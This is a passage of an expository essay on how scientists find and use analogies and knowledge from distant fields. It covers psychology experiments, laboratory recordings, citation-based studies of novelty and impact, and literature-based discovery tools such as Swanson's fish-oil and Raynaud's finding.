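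These students remembered the story. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, and the students without a hint had recalled about 34 of them on average, compared with about 32 for those with a hint. They could probably also have managed the mapping, since the other group did so easily. They failed because they didn't retrieve the story when they needed it.

Groups of 12 and 15 are very small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and the general finding has been replicated. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that students solved the problem by analogy significantly more often when they received a hint.

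Gick and Holyoak also had twenty students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorise the fortress story, and then return to the problem. Only 35 per cent found the solution after reading the story and before receiving a hint, slightly fewer than among the students who read the story first. Already having an unsolved problem in mind did not appear to help students notice that the story was relevant, though this is how scientists are supposed to have sudden insights.

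People can also fail to apply an analogy after retrieving it. In another version of the story, the general splits up his troops in the same way, but only to stage a parade that the whole country can see. He has no obstacle to overcome, so the story matches the tumour problem less well. Even with a hint, only 49 per cent of students who read the parade story found the ray solution, compared with 76 per cent of those who read the attack story. This fits Gentner's claim that people rely on connected systems of relations, because the troops move in the same way in both stories but for different reasons.

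A bad analogy can also mislead people. In a third version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested cutting a path to the tumour or inserting a tube, although the problem rules out operating. Only 43 per cent of the other students suggested anything of this kind. Even the useful attack story reduced the number of other solutions students proposed, from an average of 2.1 among those who read nothing to 1.2 among those who read it.

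### Why distant memories are hard to retrieve

One objection is that these students had no reason to care about a general and his fortress, whereas a physicist uses her knowledge of light in her work. Perhaps people retrieve distant analogies easily when they know the source well and are trying to achieve something.

*Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this objection by the psychologists Trench and Minervino. Subjects had to solve problems that matched the plots of popular films they had seen many times. They used the plot in 70 per cent of trials when the problem shared both its structure and its surface details with the film, but in only 15 per cent when it shared just the structure. The same pattern appeared when people tried to persuade someone with an analogy from their own lives. So familiarity and motivation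 don't seem to be enough. A problem about a tumour reminds people of other tumours, hospitals and perhaps a sick relative, rather than of dividing an army.

People may do better if they store the idea in a more general form. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) predicted that extracting a general rule from particular stories would help. Here the rule might be "if a large force does damage on the way to its target, split it and let the parts meet there". This rule mentions neither soldiers nor rays, so a problem about either could bring it to mind. Later research suggests that comparing two stories with the same structure helps people form such rules.

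Laboratory subjects rarely retrieve a distant source without help, even when they learned it minutes earlier, but histories of science describe many people who apparently did. Scientists may be better at it than students, or selection and hindsight may make the histories misleading. One way to find out is to record scientists while they work.

### A year in four laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar did this in the 1990s. In *How scientists think*, he describes spending a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at one American university. During the first four months, he got to know the scientists and concluded that new ideas often came up at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presented recent results and the others questioned them and suggested explanations or further experiments. Dunbar recorded the meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after.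 He followed 19 research projects and happened to be recording when one scientist made a discovery.

The meetings gave him something like a record of scientists thinking aloud. He preferred them to interviews and laboratory notebooks because the scientists often couldn't remember how they had arrived at an idea.

For his study of analogy, Dunbar took four meetings from each laboratory. Two people independently marked every point where a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. They left out bare statements that two things were alike. They found 99 analogies, about six per meeting, and Dunbar sorted them by the distance between source and target:

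| Source of the analogy | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The same organism (local) | Using how HIV works in the body to design a version for the test tube | 40 |
| Another organism (regional) | Comparing the Ebola virus with the herpes virus | 57 |
| Outside biology (distant) | Comparing a chance laboratory result with a monkey typing Shakespeare | 2 |

Only two of the analogies, about 2 per cent, came from outside biology, and the scientists used both to explain something to their colleagues. Dunbar had two more examples from meetings outside this sample, and these were also used to explain something. When the scientists needed a new hypothesis, they tended to look at other organisms. For example, someone studying a malaria gene might find a similar gene in clams and suppose that the two genes do the same job.

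The students couldn't find the fortress analogy, but the scientists usually found analogies within the same organism by remembering a particular experiment, most often one from their own laboratory. For analogies with other organisms, they often searched a computer database for genes with sequences similar to the one they were studying. These searches produced 31 of the 57 analogies with other organisms, or almost a third of all the analogies at these meetings. The scientists still had to decide what each match meant.

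Dunbar also concluded that laboratories got past problems more easily when their members had different but overlapping backgrounds. People with the same training tend to know the same things, so a second person adds few analogies that the first couldn't have thought of. Colleagues also corrected each other's mistakes. At one meeting in the HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data, and his colleagues limited, extended, replaced or rejected 7 of them. With only four laboratories, though, it is hard to separate the effect of mixed backgrounds from the laboratories' other differences. The backgrounds were also mostly within biology, so the finding supports mixing different kinds of biologists but is little evidence about whether adding an economist would help.

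Defenders of distant analogies could reply that the rare ones may matter most. At a rate of two in 16 meetings, a laboratory that meets every week would produce about six a year. If one of these led to an important discovery every ten years, it might be worth more than hundreds of comparisons between viruses. Dunbar's figures can't rule this out. The scientists used 23 analogies to form hypotheses, and none came from outside biology. But if we treat those 23 as independent, finding none is compatible with a true share from outside biology of up to about 12 per cent. The recordings also miss ideas that scientists have outside meetings, such as Luria's, which he said came to him at a dance.

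However, these laboratories were very productive. All four projects Dunbar followed in one of them led to significant results published in major journals. If distant analogies were essential to good science, he would probably have heard more of them.

The sample also covers only molecular biology at one university, and that field is unusually well suited to near analogies. Living things share ancestors, so similar genes in a clam and a parasite often do similar jobs, and biologists can look them up in databases. Physicists trying to understand a new kind of force would have no comparable database and might have to look farther away for analogies. I therefore expect distant analogies to be more common in young fields, though Dunbar's data can't show whether they are.

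### Explaining an idea and having one

Scientists used all four of Dunbar's distant analogies to explain something, which suggests another answer to the puzzle. They may find an idea by near analogy or some other route, then look for a vivid comparison to explain it to people outside the field. People who later read their lectures and memoirs could easily mistake that comparison for the origin of the idea. Near analogies would leave fewer traces. In interviews after the meetings, Dunbar's scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had just used.

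Saner and Schunn found further evidence for this in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, which compared a psychology research group's meetings with formal talks to a larger audience. They treated the talks as a later stage in an idea's development. Nobody in the group's meetings reasoned with an analogy between very different fields, but speakers in the formal talks often did. Near analogies remained an important source of new ideas and solutions.

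This comparison doesn't follow a single idea from its origin to its presentation. An audience at a formal talk also knows less about the subject than the speaker's research group, so the speaker has good reason to offer an analogy to something familiar. But that supports the point about history, because a scientist has more reason to add a distant analogy when she tells the story of a discovery more widely.

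Not every famous analogy was necessarily added after the discovery. Luria and Delbrück used the slot machine as an explanation in their paper, as Dunbar would expect, but it may also have given Luria the idea.

The findings for engineers are very different. Schunn and Bo Christensen found in 2007 that engineering designers took analogies from their own field and from other fields about equally often. The designers used analogies from their own field mostly to identify problems and those from other fields mostly to explain ideas, but they used both kinds to solve problems. In *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, Chan and Schunn (2014) studied a team of ten professionals designing a hand-held thermal printer for children. The team used 144 analogies in a little over three hours of discussion, and 84 per cent of them were distant.

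The researchers defined distant analogies differently, so 84 per cent and 2 per cent don't show that engineers use them forty times as often as biologists. The printer study counted an analogy as distant unless its source had to do with printing or graphics. When the designers wanted to protect the part that prints, one of them thought of the flap on a video cassette and then of a rolling garage door. Both counted as distant, although a designer probably knows a great deal about covers and hinges. Dunbar didn't count a comparison between two quite different organisms as distant, because both were biological. The designers had also been asked to come up with wild ideas and to bring along products that glide smoothly over contours, which was close to the hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students so much.

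Chan and Schunn tested whether far analogies make people jump to very different ideas. They had two engineering students rate how differently each pair of proposed ideas would work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ideas that came soon after a far analogy differed from the idea just before them by 2.6 on average, compared with 3.2 for other ideas. The garage door was one of these smaller steps, since it was another way of making a cover that moves aside. When Chan and Schunn instead compared each idea with the most similar of the previous five, they found no significant difference. The odds that someone would propose a new idea were about twice as high in stretches of conversation that contained a far analogy.

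All this comes from a single team, and Chan and Schunn couldn't tell whether the far analogies caused the extra ideas or the designers used more far analogies when the discussion was going well. They also didn't measure the quality of the resulting ideas. Still, the garage door example shows that a distant source can contribute a small improvement to an idea someone already has and doesn't have to produce a revolutionary one.

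### Do experts retrieve better?

The students in the radiation experiments had no relevant expertise, which may explain why they did so much worse than Dunbar's scientists. In *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar and Blanchette (2001) noted that scientists at laboratory meetings often used analogies based on structure, whereas subjects in many memory experiments rely on superficial resemblance. They thought part of the difference came from the task. People used structure more when the experimenters asked them to generate an analogy and gave them complex situations.

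Goldwater and colleagues suspected that expertise mattered as well. A beginner in physics tends to group problems by whether they involve a ramp or a pulley, while an advanced student groups them by principles such as conservation of momentum. If experts store what they learn under such principles, a new problem can remind them of an old one that looks different. But this should work only for principles they use regularly.

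To test this, they asked people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like … because …". A helium balloon floats because it is less dense than the surrounding air. Geoscientists routinely use the same principle, for example to explain the movements of the Earth's plates. A good answer would compare the balloon to hot water rising in a cold sea, while a weaker one would say it is like a kite because both are in the air.

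Some people received only a general request for an analogy. Others received a prompt to look for two things with the same cause. For comparison, the researchers also asked about catching a cold, a subject on which none of the groups were experts. The table gives the share of people whose analogy rested on a shared cause, counting only correct causes for the balloon:

| Group | Balloon, no prompt | Balloon, prompt | Cold, no prompt | Cold, prompt |
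|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Less advanced geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| Non-scientists | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

With a prompt, 71 per cent of the vision scientists gave a correct cause for the balloon, so most of them evidently knew why balloons float. Without the prompt, only 1 of 28 used that knowledge. The expert geoscientists did equally well with and without the prompt, but when asked about catching a cold, they needed it as much as anyone else.

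These results fit the idea that expertise helps with retrieval, but only within the expert's own subject. The groups were fairly small, with 21 to 64 people per condition, and may have differed in ways other than expertise. The task was also easier than discovery, because even people without the prompt knew they were supposed to produce an analogy, whereas the students given the tumour problem had to think of using one. And hot water in a cold sea is quite close to a balloon, since both involve fluids and density.

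The vision scientists had the relevant knowledge but mostly didn't use it. Having heard of many principles seems to be less useful than having worked with them so often that new problems bring them to mind. Nobody can get that much practice in every science, but people may be able to get it in several. In another experiment that Goldwater and colleagues describe, students sorted descriptions of events from biology, economics, electronics and other fields. Social science students grouped these by field, while students in a programme with intensive training across the sciences grouped them by causal structure, putting a feedback loop in an economy with a feedback loop in a circuit. The students in the programme may have been unusual to begin with, but they had learned to see the kind of similarity that Gick and Holyoak's students missed.

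## Does research that combines distant fields have more impact?

Famous stories are a biased sample of discoveries, and Dunbar's four laboratories were too few to catch a rare but valuable distant analogy. Publication databases help with both problems because they contain millions of papers, including obscure ones. Nobody can search that many papers for analogies, so researchers instead score how unusual the mixture of works in a paper's reference list is, then check whether papers with unusual mixtures are cited more. This measures recombination better than analogy, because a reference list shows which fields the scientists drew on but not whether they saw any likeness between them.

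### Mostly conventional, slightly odd

The best-known study is by Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, who examined 17.9 million papers from all the sciences. They took every pair of works in each reference list, noted which two journals the works came from, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred in a given year. To find out what chance would produce, they had a computer repeatedly shuffle the citations between papers while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. The score for a pair of journals is

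*z* = (actual count − average count in the shuffles) / standard deviation of the shuffles.

Suppose two journals are cited together 100 times in an average shuffle, with a standard deviation of 10. If scientists actually cite them together 250 times, *z* is 15 and the pair is conventional, while at 60 times *z* is −4 and the pair is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

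Uzzi and colleagues then gave each paper two numbers. The median of its *z* scores measures how conventional its typical pair is. The tenth percentile, the score that a tenth of its pairs fall below, indicates whether it has an unusual "tail". A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs. If one reference comes from a journal that is hardly ever cited with the others, 19 pairs, or a tenth, are unusual. So about one odd reference in twenty can give a paper an unusual tail and leave its median almost unchanged.

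They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent with the most citations eight years after publication. These are the results for papers from the 1990s:

| Typical pair of journals | Unusual tail? | Share of papers that were hits |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Yes | 9.11% |
| More conventional than in most papers | No | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Yes | 5.33% |
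| Less conventional than in most papers | No | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were thus very conventional, with a small unusual part. Hit rates were highest among papers whose typical pair was more conventional than that of about 85 to 95 per cent of papers. Uzzi and colleagues found much the same pattern in other decades and across 243 fields.

However, only 6.7 per cent of papers belonged to the group with the highest hit rate. At 9.11 hits per hundred, that group produced about 12 per cent of all hits (0.6 of the 5 in every hundred papers), so most influential papers were of other kinds. Step 1 of the argument is that important discoveries have often used knowledge from outside their own field. These results support only the weaker claim that papers firmly rooted in their field seem more likely to be hits when they also contain a small unusual element.

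The ingredient need not come from a distant field, either. In the 1990s, only 40.1 per cent of pairs of journals from different disciplines scored below zero, so most were conventional. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, where physicists have long worked with chemists and engineers. The scores also leave out everyday knowledge because they are based only on pairs of journals, so Luria and Delbrück's paper would get no credit for the slot machine.

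### Surprising papers

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied whole combinations instead of pairs, using nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They recorded each paper's *contents* (the keywords that describe its subject and methods) and *contexts* (the journals it cites). They then trained a model on past papers to predict which combinations would appear the following year.

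The model gives each keyword or journal a set of probabilities of belonging to various groups, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. To see how well some items fit together, it multiplies their probabilities of belonging to the same group, adds up the results for all the groups, and multiplies the sum by each item's popularity. Suppose there are only two groups and four equally popular journals, each belonging to the first group with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. The sum is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 0.656. If we replace one journal with another whose probabilities are reversed, the sum falls to 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.1³ × 0.9, or about 0.074, which makes the combination about nine times less likely.

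A paper can therefore be surprising under this model and still be mostly conventional, like the most successful papers in Uzzi and colleagues' study. But the two measures differ. A paper with two journals from each group would be even more surprising under the model. Uzzi and colleagues, however, found that papers with an unusual tail and a less conventional median did little better than average.

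Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10 per cent most cited papers published that year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising sets of journals were about four times as likely. Papers that were most surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

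These differences are large, but citations measure attention. One paper that Shi and Evans discuss introduced a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. The journals it cited were more surprising than those of 97 per cent of papers, but its keywords were more surprising than those of only 15 per cent. It became one of the 15 most cited papers ever because so many biologists used the program, but Shi and Evans say it was not itself a surprising biomedical discovery. Papers that won a Nobel Prize had surprising keywords but cited less surprising journals than average. Shi and Evans think this is because each prize committee belongs to a discipline and undervalues work that crosses its boundaries. Another possibility is that committees look for discoveries, and that many discoveries come from new combinations within a field.

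A paper that draws on two fields may also get more citations simply because two groups of scientists have a reason to read it. Citation habits also differ between fields. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, published in 2015, found that research combining distant fields had more impact. But it mentions an earlier study of Dutch physicists, in which groups that published more outside physics had less impact. That gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures of impact instead of raw citation counts.

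Peer review could produce a similar effect, because these databases contain only work that reviewers accepted. Suppose there are 100 conventional manuscripts and 100 unusual ones, with ten excellent manuscripts in each group. Reviewers accept all the excellent ones, plus 40 of the other conventional manuscripts but only 10 of the other unusual ones. Excellent papers would then make up a fifth of the published conventional papers and half of the published unusual ones, even though combining fields had not improved any manuscript. Shi and Evans had no rejected manuscripts to check this with, but they expect that their result depends partly on reviewers' scepticism of new work. They also leave open whether crossing fields causes success.

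### Risk and slow recognition

Combining knowledge in unusual ways can raise both the chance of a hit and the chance of failure. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) quotes Schilling and Green's conclusion that such combinations lead to new results "with greater variance in performance". If so, trying one might be reasonable for a scientist who wants one great success, but unwise for a scientist who needs three respectable papers before her contract ends.

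Papers that combine distant fields can also take longer to be recognised. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan searched the references of papers from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Papers with the most new pairs were more likely to be among the top 1 per cent for citations in the long run, but not within the first three years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Counting citations over a short period can therefore understate the impact of unusual combinations, so not all the biases in these statistics favour research that combines distant fields.

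Research that uses AI tools is another reason not to treat citations as a sign of breadth. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but together they covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent smaller. Perhaps AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data, where many others are already working. Most of the papers that used AI used it to analyse data, so they are weak evidence of what a language model with broad knowledge would do. The study also doesn't show that AI caused the extra citations, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted it first.

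### Do outsiders do better?

Shi and Evans studied scientists' backgrounds as well as the references in their papers. They measured the distance between the fields in which a paper's authors had published before and the journal in which the new paper appeared, and called a long distance an *expedition*. The biomedical papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Authors with varied careers, and teams with an unusual mixture of fields, also did better than average, but the link was weaker. For patents, expeditions made no significant difference.

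However, a 2025 study in *Nature*, *The pivot penalty in research*, suggests that outsiders are at a disadvantage. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues compared the journals a scientist cites in a new paper with the journals she cited before. The more the journals differed, the less impact the new paper tended to have, and this penalty had grown over five decades.

The two results may be compatible because they measure different kinds of movement. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal but still relies on the physics she knows has gone on a long expedition without changing her reading much. If she instead drops physics and takes up the biological literature, she has made a large pivot. If this explains the difference, outsiders succeed by using the expertise they already have, and do worse when they abandon it.

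Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who had worked outside his speciality, takes the penalty as a sign that science is biased against people who explore. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025), on insiders and outsiders who do research with language models, suggests that outsiders have fresh ideas but struggle to get recognition. Newcomers may also make more mistakes. Citation counts can't separate these explanations, because a good paper that people overlook can have as few citations as a bad one.

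Outsiders are easier to judge when someone wants a particular problem solved and can test the answers. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted the problems on InnoCentive, a website where outsiders compete for prizes, and offered about $30,000 on average. They reviewed the solutions without knowing who had sent them. On average, about 240 people read the details of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The companies accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems.

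Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 people who gave complete answers, 39 of whom had won, those farther from the problem were more likely to win, after allowing for other differences. The paper reports a 3.3 per cent increase in the odds of winning per step, which would raise the odds by only about a fifth across the whole scale. But this type of statistical model usually gives changes in probability, and 3.3 percentage points per step would be a lot when only 12 per cent of the sample won. The estimate is shaky on either reading, because the effect was no longer significant even at the 10 per cent level when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams.

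The winners were not generalists, and people who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better. Almost three-quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on earlier ones, their own or other people's. In one case, a company couldn't work out whether a tissue change seen in its research was a sign of toxicity. The winner, a specialist in protein crystallography (the study of protein structures using crystals), used methods that were routine in her field. The company had not expected an answer from that field. This is good evidence for step 2 of the argument, that nobody can tell in advance which outside knowledge a problem will need. But the company got the answer by asking many specialists, none of whom had to know every field.

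InnoCentive is also a favourable setting for outsiders. The companies' own experts had already tried the obvious approaches, so someone with a different approach had a better chance of solving the problems that remained. People also chose which problems to attempt, and those who had no idea how to begin would not have submitted anything. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that success may well fall again at greater distances. Women were more likely to win than men, which may be partly because of self-selection. They were less likely to enter, so perhaps those who did were especially confident of their solutions.

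### The burden of knowledge

Scientists may be learning less outside their own fields, even if such knowledge is useful. The economist Benjamin Jones, one of Uzzi's co-authors, explained why in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008). Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited speed, so as a field accumulates knowledge, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, or they can specialise and work with others who know the rest.

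In Jones's model, the amount a person has to learn is *b* × *D*, where *b* is the breadth of her expertise and *D* is the depth of knowledge in her field. If the depth doubles, she has to halve her breadth to avoid studying more.

Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35 per cent, from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which people obtained their first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technical fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 per cent increase in specialisation per decade.

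Other changes, such as companies organising research differently, could have produced these trends, but Jones also compared fields. He estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more of these predecessors had larger teams, and inventors working alone switched fields less often in deeper areas. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical fields. Inventors in deep fields apparently don't study much longer than others, so they have to specialise more.

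Jones gives the microprocessor as one example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how. All three worked in electronics, so the burden of knowledge can divide even a single field between people who can't do each other's work.

Teams seem to recover some of the lost breadth. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual pairs of journals in the references of 49.7 per cent of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1 per cent of single-author papers, though the typical pair was equally conventional in both. But larger teams also got more citations than smaller ones with the same mixture of references, so their extra citations must come partly from something else, such as more money or more colleagues who cite them.

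The burden of knowledge makes it harder to draw conclusions about machines from these statistics. Distant combinations may be rare in published papers because few are worth making, or because hardly anyone knows two distant fields well enough to make them. A system that could learn much faster than a person might find good combinations that no scientist has tried, and a database of published papers can't show how many exist.

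## Can teams, search tools or narrow programs replace one broad mind?

Even if discovery needs knowledge from many fields, one discoverer doesn't have to hold all of it. A simple program can search a database that stores the knowledge, or many specialists can each hold a part. A program may also solve some problems after learning almost nothing outside them. If any of these arrangements works well enough, the discoverer may not need to be general.

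### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

When people with Raynaud's syndrome get cold, small blood vessels in their fingers close and the fingers turn white and numb. By the mid-1980s, two groups of medical articles together suggested a treatment. Some researchers had reported that these patients tend to have thick blood whose platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stick together readily. Others had reported that fish oil contains a fatty acid that makes blood less thick and platelets less sticky. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes how Don Swanson went through the titles by hand and noticed that the two groups of articles never cited each other. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

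Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a doctor, as Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, points out. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", because anyone could read the pieces in a library but nobody had put them together. Researchers who followed him call his method the A-B-C model:

1. Start with a term A, such as Raynaud's syndrome.
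2. Collect the terms B that appear with A in the literature, such as blood viscosity and platelet aggregation.
3. For each B, collect the terms C that appear with it, such as fish oil.
4. Drop every C that some article already connects with A.
5. Ask someone who knows the subject whether the remaining connections make sense.

This version is called *open discovery* because the searcher doesn't know C in advance. In *closed discovery*, she already suspects that A and C are related and looks only for the terms B that could explain why.

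A computer can do steps 2 to 4 for every term at once. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, use a table *M* whose entry *m*ᵢⱼ is above zero if an article relates term *i* to term *j*, and otherwise zero. If each relation is entered as 1, multiplying the table by itself gives a new table whose entry for *i* and *k* is the sum of *m*ᵢⱼ*m*ⱼₖ over all *j*, the number of terms that link *i* to *k*. If the links were blood viscosity, platelet aggregation and the reactivity of blood vessels, the entry for Raynaud's and fish oil would be 3. The program reports a hidden connection wherever this number is above zero and no article relates the two terms directly.

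*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial of the idea in 32 patients. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which. They exposed the patients to cold water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks.

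The researchers concluded that fish oil helped people with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness. In the primary group, five of the 11 patients who took fish oil no longer had an attack in the cold at a later visit, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives about 0.16 on the same counts. The result was encouraging, but the trial was much too small to establish fish oil as a treatment.

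Swanson (1989) argued in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, that the trial supported his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. The trial does support his hypothesis about fish oil, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because one success doesn't show how many of the method's other suggestions would fail. The doctors also had their own reason to try fish oil, since its fatty acids were known to help blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply. They reported their first results in 1988, so specialists may have been about to make the connection without Swanson.

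Swanson had Raynaud's himself and suffered from migraines, the subject of his second discovery, according to the blog post *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, so his choice of diseases wasn't random. The post draws on a 2009 critique to argue that his method mainly gathers evidence for a hunch somebody already has. That seems partly fair, but the articles he found were real, and doctors can test a hunch more easily when it has published evidence behind it.

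### A billion possible links

The A-B-C model produces far too many connections. If each term has links to 200 others, two steps lead to as many as 40,000. Preiss (2019), in *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?*, gives the example of clinical trials, where words such as "patients" and "weeks" connect almost everything with everything else. Even after filtering out such words, many of the remaining connections are true but obvious to anyone in the field.

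Preiss and Stevenson measured the problem on the medical literature up to the end of 2005. Their program generated every connection that needed one linking term, and they checked which of these pairs appeared as a relation in abstracts from 2006 to 2015:

| Filter | Pairs proposed | Pairs in later abstracts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging synonyms only | 1,049 million | 526,363 | 0.05% |
| Also removing unhelpful categories, chosen by hand | 387 million | 268,327 | 0.07% |
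| Also cutting links between very common terms | 131 million | 213,193 | 0.16% |

Even the best filter left about 615 candidates for every pair that later appeared in the literature. If a specialist needed an hour to judge each candidate, she would spend about 15 working weeks to find one such pair, which might be trivial. These figures may slightly understate the method's value, since some of the other candidates may be true but still unpublished. But the filter also discarded about 60 per cent of the pairs that later appeared.

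Most of the filtered searches missed Swanson's connection between fish oil and Raynaud's. When Preiss and Stevenson merged synonyms but used no other filter, the search found only two terms linking the two, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". This is partly because the program that extracted the relations had missed the right ones. The result is still awkward because, as Bekhuis notes, researchers almost always judge new versions of the method by whether they can find Swanson's discoveries again.

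Better ranking helps a little. Preiss tried to find interesting connections by treating them as anomalies among many dull ones. Her program generated 5.7 million new pairs from the relations in a 2014 medical thesaurus, but only 24,772 new relations entered the thesaurus over the next three years. One of her methods cut the list to 2.4 million. According to Thilakaratne and colleagues, most ranking methods rely on similarity, which favours incremental discoveries. A more recent tool, *SKiM-GPT*, combines the search with a language model that evaluates the hypotheses.

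The computer did only part of the job, because recognising a plausible biological pathway in a list of linking terms generally requires "human expertise and judgment", as Swanson writes in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011). But that expertise covers only one disease and a few substances. The breadth comes from the index, which can hold millions of articles without any understanding of medicine.

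### Searching for the same problem in another field

The A-B-C model depends on a shared term, so it would not have connected bacteria with slot machines, because articles about the two had no informative words in common. A tool for finding analogies between distant fields has to compare descriptions without relying on the words for the things described.

Hope, Kittur and two colleagues tried this in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017), using 8,500 ideas submitted to Quirky, a website for inventors. One was a pet's water bowl that fits into a car's cup holder and has a one-way valve to stop overflow. Four online workers read each idea and marked the words about its *purpose* (what it is good for) and its *mechanism* (how it works). The researchers turned each idea's marked words into two lists of 300 numbers, one for purpose and one for mechanism, so that ideas with similar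 purposes had similar purpose lists, and likewise for mechanisms. They then trained a neural network to produce both lists from the text of an unmarked idea.

To find a useful analogy for product *i*, the program looks for the product *j* that has

the smallest *d*ₚ(*i*, *j*), provided that *d*ₘ(*i*, *j*) ≥ *t*,

where *d*ₚ is the distance between the purposes, *d*ₘ is the distance between the mechanisms, and *t* is a threshold that the user sets. For the water bowl, this might produce a spill-proof baby cup that works in some other way. Reversing the roles of purpose and mechanism finds new uses for an existing device.

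Hope and Kittur report that this method found analogies more accurately and completely than ordinary text searches did. When they gave people the results as inspiration for new product ideas, judges rated a larger share of the ideas positively than with the other search methods, by at least 25 per cent in relative terms. The program retrieved the examples but left most of the mapping to people, who still had to see how an example applied to their problem and turn it into an idea. Product ideas are also easier to compare than scientific theories, because nearly every product has a purpose that a few words can describe.

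A designer may care about only one part of a product. In *Analogy Mining for Specific Design Needs* (2017), a follow-up that uses the same collection, one designer wants a soap holder that adjusts to bars of different sizes, and another wants one that drains soapy water. If the first designer tells the system to replace "soap" with the more general "personal product", it looks for other personal products that adjust to different sizes. The designer has to decide which details don't matter, which is a large part of making an analogy.

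*Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) goes further and removes the names of fields and methods. A language model reads each paper and describes what it computes in neutral terms. For example, it must describe PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, as a random walk on a network, without using the name. It also fills in a few standard labels, such as the kind of data and the form of the problem. A simple program then compares the words in these descriptions and looks for close matches between papers from different fields. The descriptions resemble the general rule that Gick and Holyoak hoped students would extract from the fortress story.

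Kulikowski tested the method on 109 papers from 18 families, each made up of papers that use the same mathematics across several fields. Of the 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, 210 were true matches. He scored each search by average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one and about 0.04 if the order is random. Comparing the papers' abstracts scored 0.222, comparing the neutral descriptions scored 0.513, and adding the labels raised this to 0.557. Four programs built to compare scientific papers scored between 0.095 and 0.182 on the abstracts. Three of them were trained partly on citations, which tend to stay within a field.

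He also checked that the descriptions captured the mathematics. A second language model wrote two versions of each of ten papers, one that changed only the field and one that changed only the computation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the descriptions' similarity to the originals was 0.72 when the field changed and 0.46 when the computation changed. For the abstracts, the figures were 0.50 and 0.55.

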